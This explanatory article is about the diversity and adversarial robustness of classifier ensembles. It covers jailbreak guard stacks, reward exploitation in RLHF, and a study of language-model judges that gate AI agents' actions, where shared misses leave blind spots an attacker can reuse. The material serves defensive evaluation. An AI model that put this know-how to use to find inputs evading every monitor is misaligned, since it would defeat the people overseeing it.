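# Robustness of diverse classifier ensembles to inputs optimised against them

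## What is a classifier ensemble, and why would disagreement help?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories, such as spam or not spam for an email. Most classifiers today are machine-learning models, which learn their rules from labelled examples. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models, called its members, into one decision. It often makes fewer mistakes than any single member, and engineers commonly choose members that differ so that one may correctly classify an input that another gets wrong.

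Engineers normally measure how much the members differ on a fixed sample of test inputs. But an attacker can search for inputs on which every member fails, and so can a training process that is rewarded for finding them. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned systems, investigate whether diversity still protects the ensemble against such a search. The question applies to image recognition, chatbot filters and the scoring models that developers use to train chatbots.

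One example of an ensemble is a detector of phishing pages, the fake login pages that collect passwords. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a commercial detector in which several models examine different aspects of a page's image. Suppose one model looks for a bank's logo and another looks at the layout. A forger who blurs the logo may get past the logo model but still be caught by the layout model. Forgers do use such methods. Among 4,600 samples that the commercial system had marked as uncertain, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones, whose creators had relied on simple cropping, masking and blurring.

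### Combining the members' outputs

An aggregation rule turns the members' outputs into the ensemble's decision. The choice of rule fixes what an attacker has to accomplish.

| Aggregation rule | How it works | What an attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | Take the mean of the members' scores or probabilities | A wrong mean; one badly fooled member can outweigh others that are mildly right |
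| Majority vote | Take the answer that more than half the members give | More than half the members wrong |
| Veto by any member | Block the input if a single member objects | Every member fooled |
| Lowest score | Use the lowest of the members' scores | A high score from every member |
| Alarm on disagreement | Reject the input if the members' outputs lie too far apart | Members that are wrong in the same way |

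The alarm rule is the least familiar of these. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2017) describes a version called feature squeezing, which runs one image classifier on the original picture, a copy with fewer colours and a smoothed copy. If the predicted probabilities for any two of these differ by more than a threshold, the system flags the picture as an attack. The three "members" are the same network, so an ensemble can be much less varied than its diagram suggests.

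Stricter rules block more harmless inputs. If three members each raise a false alarm on 10% of harmless inputs, independently, a rule that lets any one member veto an input blocks 27.1% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9³). *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) found the same trade-off in classifiers that pick out members of the public among the speakers at city council meetings. When two classifiers had to agree on the label, precision reached 0.930, so 93% of the speakers given that label were members of the public. When a label from either of two was enough, recall, the share of public speakers the system found, reached 0.854. A majority vote gave the best balance of precision and recall.

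### The independence argument

*Ensemble Methods in Machine Learning* (Dietterich, 2000) uses an example of three classifiers to explain why disagreement helps. Three identical classifiers all make the same mistakes, so voting achieves nothing. But if their errors are uncorrelated, the other two may well be right when one is wrong, and the majority vote then corrects the mistake.

Put numbers on it. Let each of three members err on 10% of inputs, and let the errors be independent, so that a mistake by one member leaves the chance of a mistake by the others unchanged. Joint failure, all three being wrong on the same input, then has probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. Exactly two members err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. A majority vote fails in either case, so it errs on 2.8% of inputs. For an odd number $M$ of members with error rate $p$ and two possible answers, the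 general formula is

$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = \sum_{k=(M+1)/2}^{M} \binom{M}{k} p^k (1-p)^{M-k}.$$

In Dietterich's illustration, each of an ensemble's 21 members is wrong on 30% of inputs, but their majority vote is wrong on about 2.6%.

The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785 for groups of people who decide by vote. *Majority Voting and the Condorcet's Jury Theorem* (2020) restates it for an odd number of independent binary classifiers, each right with the same probability above one half. The paper proves that the majority's accuracy rises towards 100% as the ensemble grows.

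The benefit of majority voting depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that members beat chance. Three independent members that each err 60% of the time produce a majority that errs 64.8% of the time, so voting makes them worse. The second is that members err independently, and disagreement alone is a poor substitute for this. If three members each err on 10% of inputs and their errors never overlap, the majority is always right. But if exactly two members are wrong on each troublesome input, the majority errs on 15% of inputs, which is worse than any single member, even though one member disagrees every time. A rule that let any single member veto the decision would catch all of those inputs. The value of a given pattern of disagreement therefore depends on the aggregation rule, regardless of which statistic is used to measure diversity.

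A shared weakness harms an ensemble even more. Suppose 5% of inputs fool all three members, and the members err independently on the rest, at a rate that keeps each one's total error at 10%. All three are then wrong together on about 5.0% of inputs, fifty times the rate if all their errors were independent, and the majority vote is wrong on about 5.8%. This change can't be seen from the three individual error rates alone.

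Classifiers' errors are not independent even on ordinary data, with no attacker involved. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 language models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, against 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. When several models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The comparison with the best single model is a little unfair to voting, since weaker members lower a vote's accuracy whatever the correlation, but the 87% figure is hard to explain without shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found the same tendency more broadly, especially among accurate models and among models that share a developer or a base architecture. Part of the agreement may come from the questions, because some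 wrong answers are closer to the truth and better models are more likely to choose them.

Voting can help even when the classifiers' errors are only partly independent. The three council-meeting classifiers all run on the same underlying model, and only 24–30% of each one's errors were unique to it, yet their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time and beat each of them individually. Dietterich also gives two reasons for ensembles to work that go beyond the arithmetic. When training data are scarce, many different models fit them equally well, and a vote lowers the risk of having picked a bad one. A combination of models can also represent patterns that no single member could. These are reasons to expect fewer ordinary mistakes, but they don't account for someone deliberately trying to cause mistakes.

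### Adversarial examples, jailbreaks and reward models

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In the notation of He and colleagues, a classifier $F$ labels an input $x$ correctly as $y$, and the attacker looks for a nearby input $x^*$ with $F(x^*) \neq y$. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong label. Researchers measure how near the two inputs are with a distance $d$, and usually limit it to a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, so that $d(x, x^*) \le \varepsilon$. To fool an undefended classifier of small colour photographs, He and colleagues needed an average distance of only 0.214, where distance is the square root of the summed squared changes over the whole picture and every colour value is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Researchers studied such attacks on spam filters as early as 2004. In 2013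 two groups independently showed how to find adversarial examples by gradient methods, which compute how each small change to the input would move the classifier's output and then change the input in the most damaging direction.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to produce output its developer has tried to prevent, such as instructions for a crime. The attacker may ask the model to play a role, put the request into code or translate it into a less common language. The attacker usually has no perturbation budget, since the whole prompt can be rewritten as long as the answer remains useful. Developers respond with guard classifiers, models that judge whether to block a prompt or a response, and often run several defences together in a safeguard stack, where any one of them can block the request. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) points out that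 such a stack is an ensemble with a veto, and that the usual reason for building it is the ensemble argument that one detector may catch what another misses. Vassilev and colleagues warn that a guard's failures may correlate with those of the model it protects.

A reward model scores the outputs of another model, and training then raises that score. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. People compare two responses, $y_w$ and $y_l$, to the same prompt $x$ and choose the better one, $y_w$. The developer fits a scoring function $r$ under which the probability of that choice is

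$$P(y_w \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward model is therefore similar to a classifier that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting far from its starting behaviour. Without that penalty, training can exploit the reward model's weaknesses, raising the score without improving the quality it was meant to measure. This is called reward exploitation. The search for high scores puts the same kind of pressure on the reward model as an attacker would, even though nobody intends an attack.

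### Kinds of attacker

A claim of robustness is hard to interpret without knowing the type of attacker. A static attacker makes adversarial inputs with an existing method and ignores the defence, while an adaptive attacker knows about the defence and designs the search to beat it. Defences that looked strong against static attacks have often failed against adaptive ones, so a high score against a static attack is weak evidence of robustness.

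Attackers also differ in what they can see.

- A transfer attacker has no need to touch the target while searching. They build or download a substitute model, optimise an input against that, and submit the result, hoping that it also fools the target.
- A query-based attacker sends inputs to the target and watches what comes back. If the system returns scores, small changes in the score reveal which direction to move in. If it returns only a final label, the attacker can still feel their way along the boundary between two labels. Vassilev and colleagues put the typical cost of recent methods below 1,000 queries.
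- A full-knowledge attacker, often called a white-box attacker, has the architecture and parameters of every member as well as the aggregation rule, and can compute gradients directly. Few real criminals are in this position. Researchers assume it anyway, because it tests the worst case.

Vassilev and colleagues classify adaptive attacks as full-knowledge attacks, but an attacker with only query access can also adapt, for instance by tailoring the search to a veto after learning that the system uses one. The aggregation rule affects how much each query reveals, since an averaged probability gives the attacker more information than a response of only "blocked".

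### An optimiser picks its own inputs

The 0.1% joint failure rate applies to inputs drawn at random from some distribution. Whether the members' errors are independent depends on that distribution as well as on the members, so the same members can have entirely different error rates and correlations on other inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed state that multiplying two jailbreak defences' failure rates is correct only when both defences face the same inputs and their errors on those inputs have zero correlation. A prompt optimised to get past one filter is generally different from the prompt that defeats the next, so failure rates from separate attacks are not measured on the same inputs.

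*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) uses a small example with one scorer and three possible outputs to show how misleading the average case can be.

| Output | How often the model produces it | True acceptability | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The score looks excellent on the model's ordinary outputs, where its correlation with true acceptability is about 0.88 and average acceptability is 0.743. Training the model to maximise the score without restraint makes it produce output C every time, which lowers average acceptability to 0.4. Output C was too rare among the ordinary outputs to affect either figure much.

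An ensemble is supposed to help because a second scorer, with different flaws, might give C a low mark. If the three members that each err 10% of the time are combined by veto, an attacker's random attempt gets through with probability 0.1%, so a thousand independent attempts succeed at least once with probability 63%. With ten members, the chance per attempt falls to one in ten billion, and blind guessing is hopeless. If the members' failures stayed independent throughout a search, every added member would multiply the attacker's work by ten, and a large ensemble of mediocre classifiers would be a very strong defence. He et al. asked in 2017 whether many defences, each only slightly effective, could be strong in combination.

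An attacker using a directed search, however, can adjust one input step by step against all the members at once instead of guessing. The attacker needs only one input that every member misclassifies, however rare such inputs are among ordinary ones. That input must be within reach, either inside the perturbation budget or among all the ways to phrase a request. Error rates on a test sample cannot show whether such an input exists or how hard it is to find, because the sample contains almost none of the inputs that the search will visit.

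## How is diversity measured, and what do the measures predict?

Most measures of diversity start from a count of how often two members are right or wrong on the same cases. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) made such a count for gates, which check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The agents are language models that use software tools, for instance to run commands or delete files. Yang gave several gates the same 560 actions, all of which they should have blocked. Two of the gates, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, were language models acting as judges. Their results were as follows.

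| | Opus right | Opus wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Haiku right** | 471 | 30 |
| **Haiku wrong** | 30 | 29 |

Each judge missed 59 actions (10.5%). If their errors were independent, they would have about six misses in common (1.1%), but they had 29 (5.2%).

### Measures for a pair of members

For two ensemble members classifying $n$ cases, let $a$ be the number both get right, $b$ the number only the first gets wrong, $c$ the number only the second gets wrong, and $d$ the number both get wrong. Four common diversity measures use only these counts.

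| Measure | Formula | Value for the two judges |
|---|---|---|
| Q statistic | $(ad-bc)/(ad+bc)$ | 0.88 |
| Error correlation, $\varphi$ | $(ad-bc)/\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}$ | 0.43 |
| Disagreement | $(b+c)/n$ | 10.7% |
| Double fault | $d/n$ | 5.2% |

Q and $\varphi$ are both zero when two members' errors are independent, positive when the members tend to fail on the same cases, and negative when they tend to fail on different ones. $\varphi$ is the ordinary correlation coefficient between two columns of zeros and ones, one for each member, where a one marks an error. Q is always at least as far from zero as $\varphi$, and it equals 1 whenever one member fails only on cases where the other also fails, even if the other makes many more errors.

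Disagreement is hard to interpret without the error rates. Two members that each err on 1% of cases can't disagree on more than 2%, even if they never share a mistake. The judges disagree on 10.7% of cases, below the 18.9% expected of independent judges with the same error rates. Double fault is the rate at which both members of a pair fail. It mixes accuracy with diversity because it falls both when the members' errors overlap less and when they make fewer errors overall.

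### From correlation to joint failure

Anyone who knows two members' error rates and their $\varphi$ can calculate exactly how often they fail together. For two indicators that equal 1 when a member errs, the covariance is the joint failure rate minus $p_1p_2$, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the members' error rates. An indicator with mean $p$ has standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, so

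$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

For the two judges this gives 0.011 + 0.43 × 0.094, or about 0.052, as observed. Independence predicts a rate of 0.011, and the excess over that rate is almost four times as large.

Alotaibi and Ahmed point out that a second defence lowers the joint failure rate whenever it blocks anything the other admits, so it can help even when the correlation is positive. Opus caught 30 of the 59 actions that Haiku missed, which halved the miss rate. An independent judge of the same accuracy would have caught about 53. Like simple multiplication, the identity holds only when both members see the same input, so it doesn't apply to a pair in which one member rewrites the prompt before passing it on.

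Unequal error rates put a ceiling on $\varphi$. Even if the more accurate member shares every one of its errors, the less accurate member still makes other errors alone. For $p_1 \le p_2$ the largest possible value is

$$\varphi_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_2)}{p_2(1-p_1)}}.$$

This matters for two of Yang's other judges, GPT-5.5, which missed 8 of the 560 actions, and Claude Sonnet, which missed 95. They shared 5 misses, whereas chance alone would produce between one and two. Their $\varphi$ is only 0.15, but its ceiling at these error rates is 0.27. Q, which has no such ceiling, is 0.79. A low $\varphi$ between a strong member and a weak one is therefore poor evidence of independence unless the ceiling is reported with it.

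With three members, pairwise correlations no longer determine the joint failure rate. Suppose each member fails on half of all inputs and every pair has a $\varphi$ of zero. If either one member or all three fail on each input, and the four possible combinations are equally common, all three fail together on a quarter of inputs. If either two members or none fail on each input, again with four equally common combinations, all three never fail together. If the members were fully independent, all three would fail together on one eighth of inputs. Under a veto rule, these three ensembles would perform very differently despite having identical pairwise statistics.

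### Measures for a whole ensemble

Kuncheva and Whitaker (2003), in *Measures of Diversity in Classifier Ensembles*, compared ten measures: four pairwise measures, averaged over all pairs of members, and six that treat the ensemble as a whole. The best known of these six use $l$, the number of the ensemble's $L$ members that get a case right.

| Measure | Calculation | Greater diversity means |
|---|---|---|
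| Entropy | Average of $\min(l, L-l)$, divided by its largest possible value | A higher value |
| Kohavi-Wolpert variance | Average of $l(L-l)/L^2$ | A higher value |
| Interrater kappa, $\kappa$ | $1 - D/\big(2\bar p(1-\bar p)\big)$, where $D$ is the average pairwise disagreement and $\bar p$ the average accuracy | A lower value |
| Difficulty, $\theta$ | Variance of $l/L$ from case to case | A lower value |

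The difficulty measure is the variance of $l/L$ across cases. It is large when the members all fail on the same cases, because $l/L$ is then always 0 or 1, and small when the errors are spread evenly over the cases. For seven members that are each right 60% of the time, Kuncheva and Whitaker give a variance of 0.240 when all seven are identical, 0.034 when they are independent and 0.004 when they mostly fail on different cases.

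The ten measures overlap heavily. Kohavi-Wolpert variance is the average disagreement multiplied by $(L-1)/2L$, and $\kappa$ is the same disagreement adjusted for accuracy. Two ensembles can therefore match on nearly all the measures and still behave quite differently. In the table below, Ensemble A is an example from Kuncheva and Whitaker, and Ensemble B is Ensemble A with its errors rearranged. Both have three members, and each member classifies 18 of 30 cases correctly.

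| | All three right | Two right | One right | None right | Majority vote right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble A | 7 | 10 | 13 | 0 | 57% |
| Ensemble B | 3 | 22 | 1 | 4 | 83% |

Both ensembles have an average disagreement of 0.51 and an average $\varphi$ of −0.065. Their entropy, Kohavi-Wolpert variance, $\kappa$, difficulty and average double fault are also the same. Yet A's majority vote is worse than any of its members, and B's is far better. The ranking reverses if any member can veto an input, because no case gets past all three members of A, but four in 30 get past all three members of B. Almost no standard diversity score would help someone choose between these ensembles.

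### Do the measures predict accuracy?

Kuncheva and Whitaker tested the measures in four experiments, and the measures predicted less well as the ensembles became more realistic. They began with simulated ensembles of three, five or nine members, in which every member had about the same accuracy and every pair had about the same Q. In these ensembles, diversity predicted the vote's gain over the best member almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of at least 0.94 in absolute value for each measure.

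Next they dropped the requirement that all pairs be equally related and listed all 563 ways in which three members, each right on 18 of 30 cases, can distribute their errors. The rank correlation with the majority vote's accuracy fell to 0.51 for Q and 0.52 for eight of the other measures. It was 0.74 for coincident failure diversity, a measure that is highest when no two members ever fail on the same case. Very high diversity was still a reliable sign in this setting that the vote would beat the individual members, since it always did so above some threshold of each measure.

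In the third experiment, Kuncheva and Whitaker used real classifiers. They built 14,700 ensembles of three simple classifiers from data on 569 breast tumours, dividing the ten features among the members in different ways. No measure had a correlation above 0.38 with the majority vote's gain over the best member, and for Q the correlation was 0.17 in absolute value. Ensembles that were less diverse by the difficulty measure even tended to gain more. The gains were small, though, so there was little for any measure to predict.

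In the last experiment, with nine members and two other data sets, the average correlation between diversity and ensemble accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.30. Double fault had a much stronger correlation in one case, −0.95, for neural networks trained on random resamples of the data. Shipp and Kuncheva, who compared ten measures with ten ways of combining classifiers, also found that double fault and difficulty tracked the majority vote reasonably well. They weren't surprised, because both measures are indirectly connected to accuracy. Measures that partly count errors ought to predict errors, so this result is little evidence of whether disagreement itself is valuable.

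These were small classifiers on small data sets, and Kuncheva and Whitaker acknowledged that other ways of building ensembles might show a stronger relationship. They mentioned AdaBoost, which trains each new member with extra weight on the cases that earlier members got wrong. They still thought it sensible to build diverse ensembles, but considered measuring diversity usefully an unsolved problem.

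### Diversity as a term in the loss

When members output numbers instead of right-or-wrong decisions, and the ensemble averages them, the ensemble's squared error is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the members' average squared distance from their mean. Suppose the correct answer is 10 and three members answer 8, 12 and 13. Their squared errors are 4, 4 and 9, or 5.67 on average. The ensemble's answer is the mean, 11, whose squared error is 1. The difference, 4.67, is the average squared distance of the three answers from 11.

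Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, called this spread the ambiguity. For members with outputs $q_i$, mean output $\bar q$ and correct answer $y$, their ambiguity decomposition is

$$(\bar q - y)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_i-y)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}(q_i-\bar q)^2.$$

The identity follows from writing each $q_i - y$ as $(q_i - \bar q) + (\bar q - y)$, squaring it and averaging over members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from a mean sum to zero. The ensemble's squared error can therefore never exceed its members' average squared error.

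Ambiguity can be calculated from the members' outputs alone, without knowing the correct answers. Since the ensemble's squared error can't be negative, the members' average error must be at least as large as the ambiguity, so strong disagreement proves that some member is badly wrong. Krogh and Vedelsby used ambiguity to choose training examples. At each step they drew 800 random inputs, found the one on which five networks disagreed most, and added it to the training set with its correct answer. The ensemble learned a simple step-shaped function considerably better this way than from randomly chosen examples.

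Low ambiguity doesn't imply low error, as Krogh and Vedelsby noted. If all three members answer 13, the ambiguity is zero but the squared error is 9. An alarm based on disagreement will miss such inputs.

The decomposition above holds only for squared error and a plain average. Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, generalise it to many other losses, a loss being any number that expresses how bad a prediction is. Leaving aside noise in the labels, their result is

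$$\text{expected loss} = \text{average bias} + \text{average variance} - \text{diversity}.$$

Bias is the loss of a member's typical prediction across the training sets it might have had. Variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to another. Diversity is the expected spread of the members' predictions around the ensemble's output, measured with the same loss. The formula holds only if the members' predictions are combined by a rule that suits the loss. For cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicted probabilities, that rule is a geometric mean of the probabilities, rescaled to sum to one. With an ordinary average of probabilities, the ensemble's loss is still no higher than its members' average loss, but the size of the benefit depends on the correct label.

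Wood and colleagues argue against simply maximising diversity, even though it has a minus sign in the expression for the loss. More diversity lowers the loss only if bias and variance stay fixed, and changing the members usually changes all three. They compared ensembles of small neural networks (20 hidden units each) with ensembles of larger ones (100 each) on images of handwritten digits. The small networks were more diverse, but their ensemble was worse because their much higher bias and variance outweighed the extra diversity.

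The formula does not hold for right-or-wrong decisions combined by majority vote. Wood and colleagues instead define the effect of diversity as the members' average error rate minus the ensemble's error rate, which can be negative. They prove that the members' outputs alone are not enough to calculate this difference, whatever the aggregation rule. An example from Kuncheva and Whitaker shows why. If two members are always right and one is always wrong, the majority vote is always right. Replacing one of the good members with a copy of the bad one makes the vote always wrong. The entropy measure stays at its maximum because the members still split two against one on every case, and it measures only how much they disagree, not which of them are right.

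### Gates for agent actions

Yang's study is a recent test of whether adding gates multiplies protection. Its stack had one rule layer, a list of 174 text patterns that match dangerous commands, and four language-model judges: GPT-5.5 and three Claude models. To compare pairs with different error rates, Yang converts each joint miss rate $P_{\text{joint}}$ into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers",

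$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the members' miss rates. This is the number of independent gates, each with miss rate $g$, that would miss as much as the actual stack does. Two independent gates score 2. For Haiku and Opus the result is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or 1.32, so the second judge added about a third of what an independent one would have. Two equally accurate gates with identical errors score 1. If their accuracy differs, the lowest possible score is somewhat higher, for the same reason that $\varphi$ has a ceiling.

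The rule layer combined much better with the judges. It missed 13.4% of the actions and Opus missed 10.5%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4%. They both missed 7 of the 560 actions, or 1.3%, which gives 2.06 equivalent layers. The same contrast appears across all the pairs. A gate can also send an action to a human for review. It's debatable whether that counts as catching the action, so Yang reports the results both ways.

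| | Two judges (6 pairs) | Rule layer and one judge (4 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$, review counted as a miss | 0.33 to 0.60 | −0.03 to 0.05 |
| $\varphi$, review counted as a catch | 0.15 to 0.60 | −0.04 to 0.04 |
| Equivalent layers, review counted as a miss | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Equivalent layers, review counted as a catch | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.80 to 2.13 |

Extra judges added little, since all four together were worth only 1.65 layers when reviews were counted as misses. A judge from another developer didn't help much either. Pairing a DeepSeek model with each of the four original judges gave 1.26 to 1.34 layers on 431 of the actions. Using a different kind of mechanism seems to matter more here than using a language model from a different developer, although one rule layer is little evidence for a general claim about mechanisms. Some of the judges' correlation may also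 come from actions that are hard for any gate.

Yang is cautious about the near-zero correlations. A formal test did not establish that the rule layer and the judges were independent, mostly because there were too few joint misses to rule out a moderate association. All three collections of actions also came from the project that built the rule layer, and its developers had added rules after seeing some of the cases. The most serious qualification is that on 558 risky code snippets from another team, most of which got past every gate, the rule-and-judge pairs were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

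Independence also helps little if a gate misses many dangerous actions. The rule layer missed 53% of them on a collection dominated by cloud services and other areas that its rules didn't cover. Even if its errors there had been perfectly independent of a judge's, it would still have let through about half of the dangerous actions the judge missed.

A gate's own accuracy is a poor guide to what it will add. For each of the four possible stacks of three judges, Yang counted how many actions an additional gate would catch that the judges had let through. With reviews counted as misses, the rule layer caught 86 in total over the four stacks, and a fourth judge caught 22. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the total stayed at 86 because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules caught. A crude list of 50 patterns, which missed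 86% of actions by itself, still caught nine that the judges had let through. Yang found this by measuring the assembled stacks directly, and neither solo accuracy nor a pairwise correlation would have revealed it.

### Averages over a given sample

Each of these measures is an average over a given set of cases. Krogh and Vedelsby average over a fixed distribution of inputs, as do Wood and colleagues, and Yang averages over collections of written actions that nobody had optimised against the gates. Alotaibi and Ahmed computed $\varphi$ under attack, but found that its value depends on the attack as well as the defences.

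A rare failure barely moves an average, as the earlier reward score example showed, and it barely moves $\varphi$ either. The rule layer and Opus have a $\varphi$ of −0.015, which is very close to independence. If one more action that defeats both were added to the 560, $\varphi$ would move to −0.002. That change would be easy to miss in a table of results, but an attacker who found the action could submit it every time. The two gates already share seven such misses. On a sample of only those seven, the joint failure rate is 100%, and $\varphi$ is undefined because neither gate's result varies. Yang therefore warns developers not to treat a score near two layers as protection against someone who is looking for the shared misses.

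## How are members chosen or trained to disagree?

The easiest way to make members differ is to vary their training. Bagging gives each member its own random resample of the training data, and a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, also varies the features that each tree can use. Neural networks differ even when trained on the same data, because they start from random weights and see the examples in random order. Resampling does little for deep networks, as Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues note in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion* (2023), and most builders rely on random starting weights and example order alone. They can also combine different architectures or, with language models, models from different developers.

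Randomly varied members may still all rely on the same features. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) trained networks independently on a toy problem with three input features, and all the networks used a roughly equal mix of the three. Gradient descent tends to find simple patterns whatever the random start, so every member may learn the simplest pattern even if it is misleading.

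### Selecting members from a pool

Ensemble pruning starts with more trained members than necessary and keeps a subset. Twelve candidates can form 4,095 ensembles and fifty can form more than 10¹⁵, so most methods are greedy, making whichever addition scores best at each step.

Margineantu and Dietterich proposed kappa pruning in 1997, as *Ensemble Pruning via Margin Maximization* (2019) recounts. For a pair of classifiers, let $\Theta_1$ be the share of cases on which they give the same label, and $\Theta_2$ the share on which they would do so by chance. Then

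$$\kappa = \frac{\Theta_1-\Theta_2}{1-\Theta_2},$$

which is 1 for a pair that always agrees and 0 for a pair that agrees only as often as chance predicts. The builder calculates $\kappa$ for every pair, takes the pair with the lowest value, then the next lowest, and stops at a size fixed in advance.

This $\kappa$ compares labels instead of errors, so the builder doesn't need the correct answers. But it penalises a pair as much for agreeing on right answers as for sharing mistakes. If two labels are equally common and two classifiers are each right 95% of the time, they must agree on at least 90% of cases, which puts their $\kappa$ at 0.8 or more. A classifier that tosses a coin has a $\kappa$ of about zero with every other member, so kappa pruning would pick it early.

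Other methods score accuracy as well as disagreement, or instead of it. *Ensemble pruning via an integer programming approach with diversity constraints* (2022) describes two of them, backfitting and direct hill climbing.

| Method | What it scores at each step | When it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa pruning | Agreement between members, lower being better | At a size fixed in advance |
| Backfitting | Accuracy of the ensemble; after each addition it also tries swapping every chosen member for one left out | At a size fixed in advance |
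| Direct hill climbing | Any fitness measure the builder selects | When every candidate is in; it then keeps the most accurate ensemble formed along the way |

Another method, diversity regularized ensemble pruning, starts with the best single classifier and scores each candidate on both error and difference from the members already chosen. *An Evolutionary Approach for Creating of Diverse Classifier Ensembles* (2022) explains that the builder sets the balance between the two.

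Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu (2026), in *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model*, applied greedy selection to 12 language models, which judged 8,366 medical statements true or false. At each step they added the model whose answers gave the most new information about the correct label. If errors are equally likely on true and false statements, the score for adding model $j$ to a chosen set $S$ is

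$$\Delta(j\mid S) = I(Y;X_j) - I(X_j;X_S) + I(E_j;E_S).$$

Here $Y$ is the correct label, $X$ stands for the models' answers, $E$ for their error indicators, and $I$ for mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term favours accurate models, and the second penalises answers that the chosen models already give. Surprisingly, the third favours a model whose errors depend on those of the chosen models, which corrects an excessive penalty in the second term. An exact copy of a single chosen model adds no information and scores zero under the full formula, but its score would be negative without the third term.

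The procedure stops at a preset number of models. Turkmen and colleagues estimated the scores on a random 80% of the statements and measured error on the other 20%. With five models the error was 16.3%, against 17.0% for the five most accurate ones. In one run the method chose models from four developers, whereas selection by accuracy took four OpenAI models in a row. Without the third term, the method gave diversity too much weight. Its third pick was GPT-4.1-nano, which ranked 11th of 12 in accuracy, and the error levelled off at about 17.3%, slightly worse than when diversity was ignored. The gain from the full method is small, though it also appeared on two other data sets.

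Adding more members is no substitute for selecting them well. Turkmen and colleagues model each error as the result of a hidden score falling below a threshold, with the same correlation $\rho$ between every pair of members' scores. Even an infinitely large ensemble then has an error rate of

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\alpha$ is each member's accuracy and $\Phi$ the cumulative normal distribution. For members that are right 80% of the time and a $\rho$ of 0.55, the average in the medical data, this floor is 12.8%. Condorcet's result has no such floor because it assumes independent errors, and under that assumption the best choice is simply the most accurate models.

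### Choosing language-model judges

Developers increasingly use panels of language models to judge other models' outputs, and several recent studies have measured how much their errors overlap. A standard summary is the effective number of judges,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi},$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\varphi$ their average pairwise error correlation. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a $\bar\varphi$ of 0.391, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independence predicts fewer than one. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average of 0.21 among ten judges, worth about 3.5. The formula can never exceed $1/\bar\varphi$, so a panel like the one with nine judges would stay below 2.6 however many similar judges joined it.

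Choosing judges from different developers helps only partly, as Yang found with agent gates. Turkmen and colleagues found hidden-score correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within a model family and 0.4 to 0.5 across families, so mixing families reduced the dependence between errors but did not remove it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) concludes that mixing families does not make judges' errors independent when the judges share a prompt. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among accurate frontier judges, including judges from different providers.

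A developer who wants judges whose errors are weakly correlated therefore has to measure the correlation on cases with known answers. The choice of judges could matter, since $\varphi$ ranged from 0.161 to 0.603 across the pairs in the nine-judge panel. The average correlation does not determine which voting rule is best, so Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the rule on trusted examples too, before applying it to new data.

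### Why the chosen pair looks too good

If a developer picks the pair with the lowest measured $\varphi$, that measurement is misleading. Suppose a developer has 12 judges, which form 66 pairs. Every judge errs on 20% of cases and every pair has a true $\varphi$ of 0.4, so no pair is better than another. The developer measures $\varphi$ for all 66 pairs on the same 100 labelled cases and picks the pair with the lowest value.

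On 100 cases, the standard error of a measured $\varphi$ is about 0.113 at these error rates. The lowest of 66 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, about 2.36 standard deviations below the mean. The winning pair's measured value is therefore roughly

$$0.4 - 2.36 \times 0.113 \approx 0.13.$$

This is an approximation because the 66 estimates are not independent. The pairs share judges and cases, which makes the lowest value somewhat less extreme. The error is still large enough to matter. If either judge can veto an input, a $\varphi$ of 0.13 implies that both miss about 6.1% of the cases they should block, but the true figure is 10.4%.

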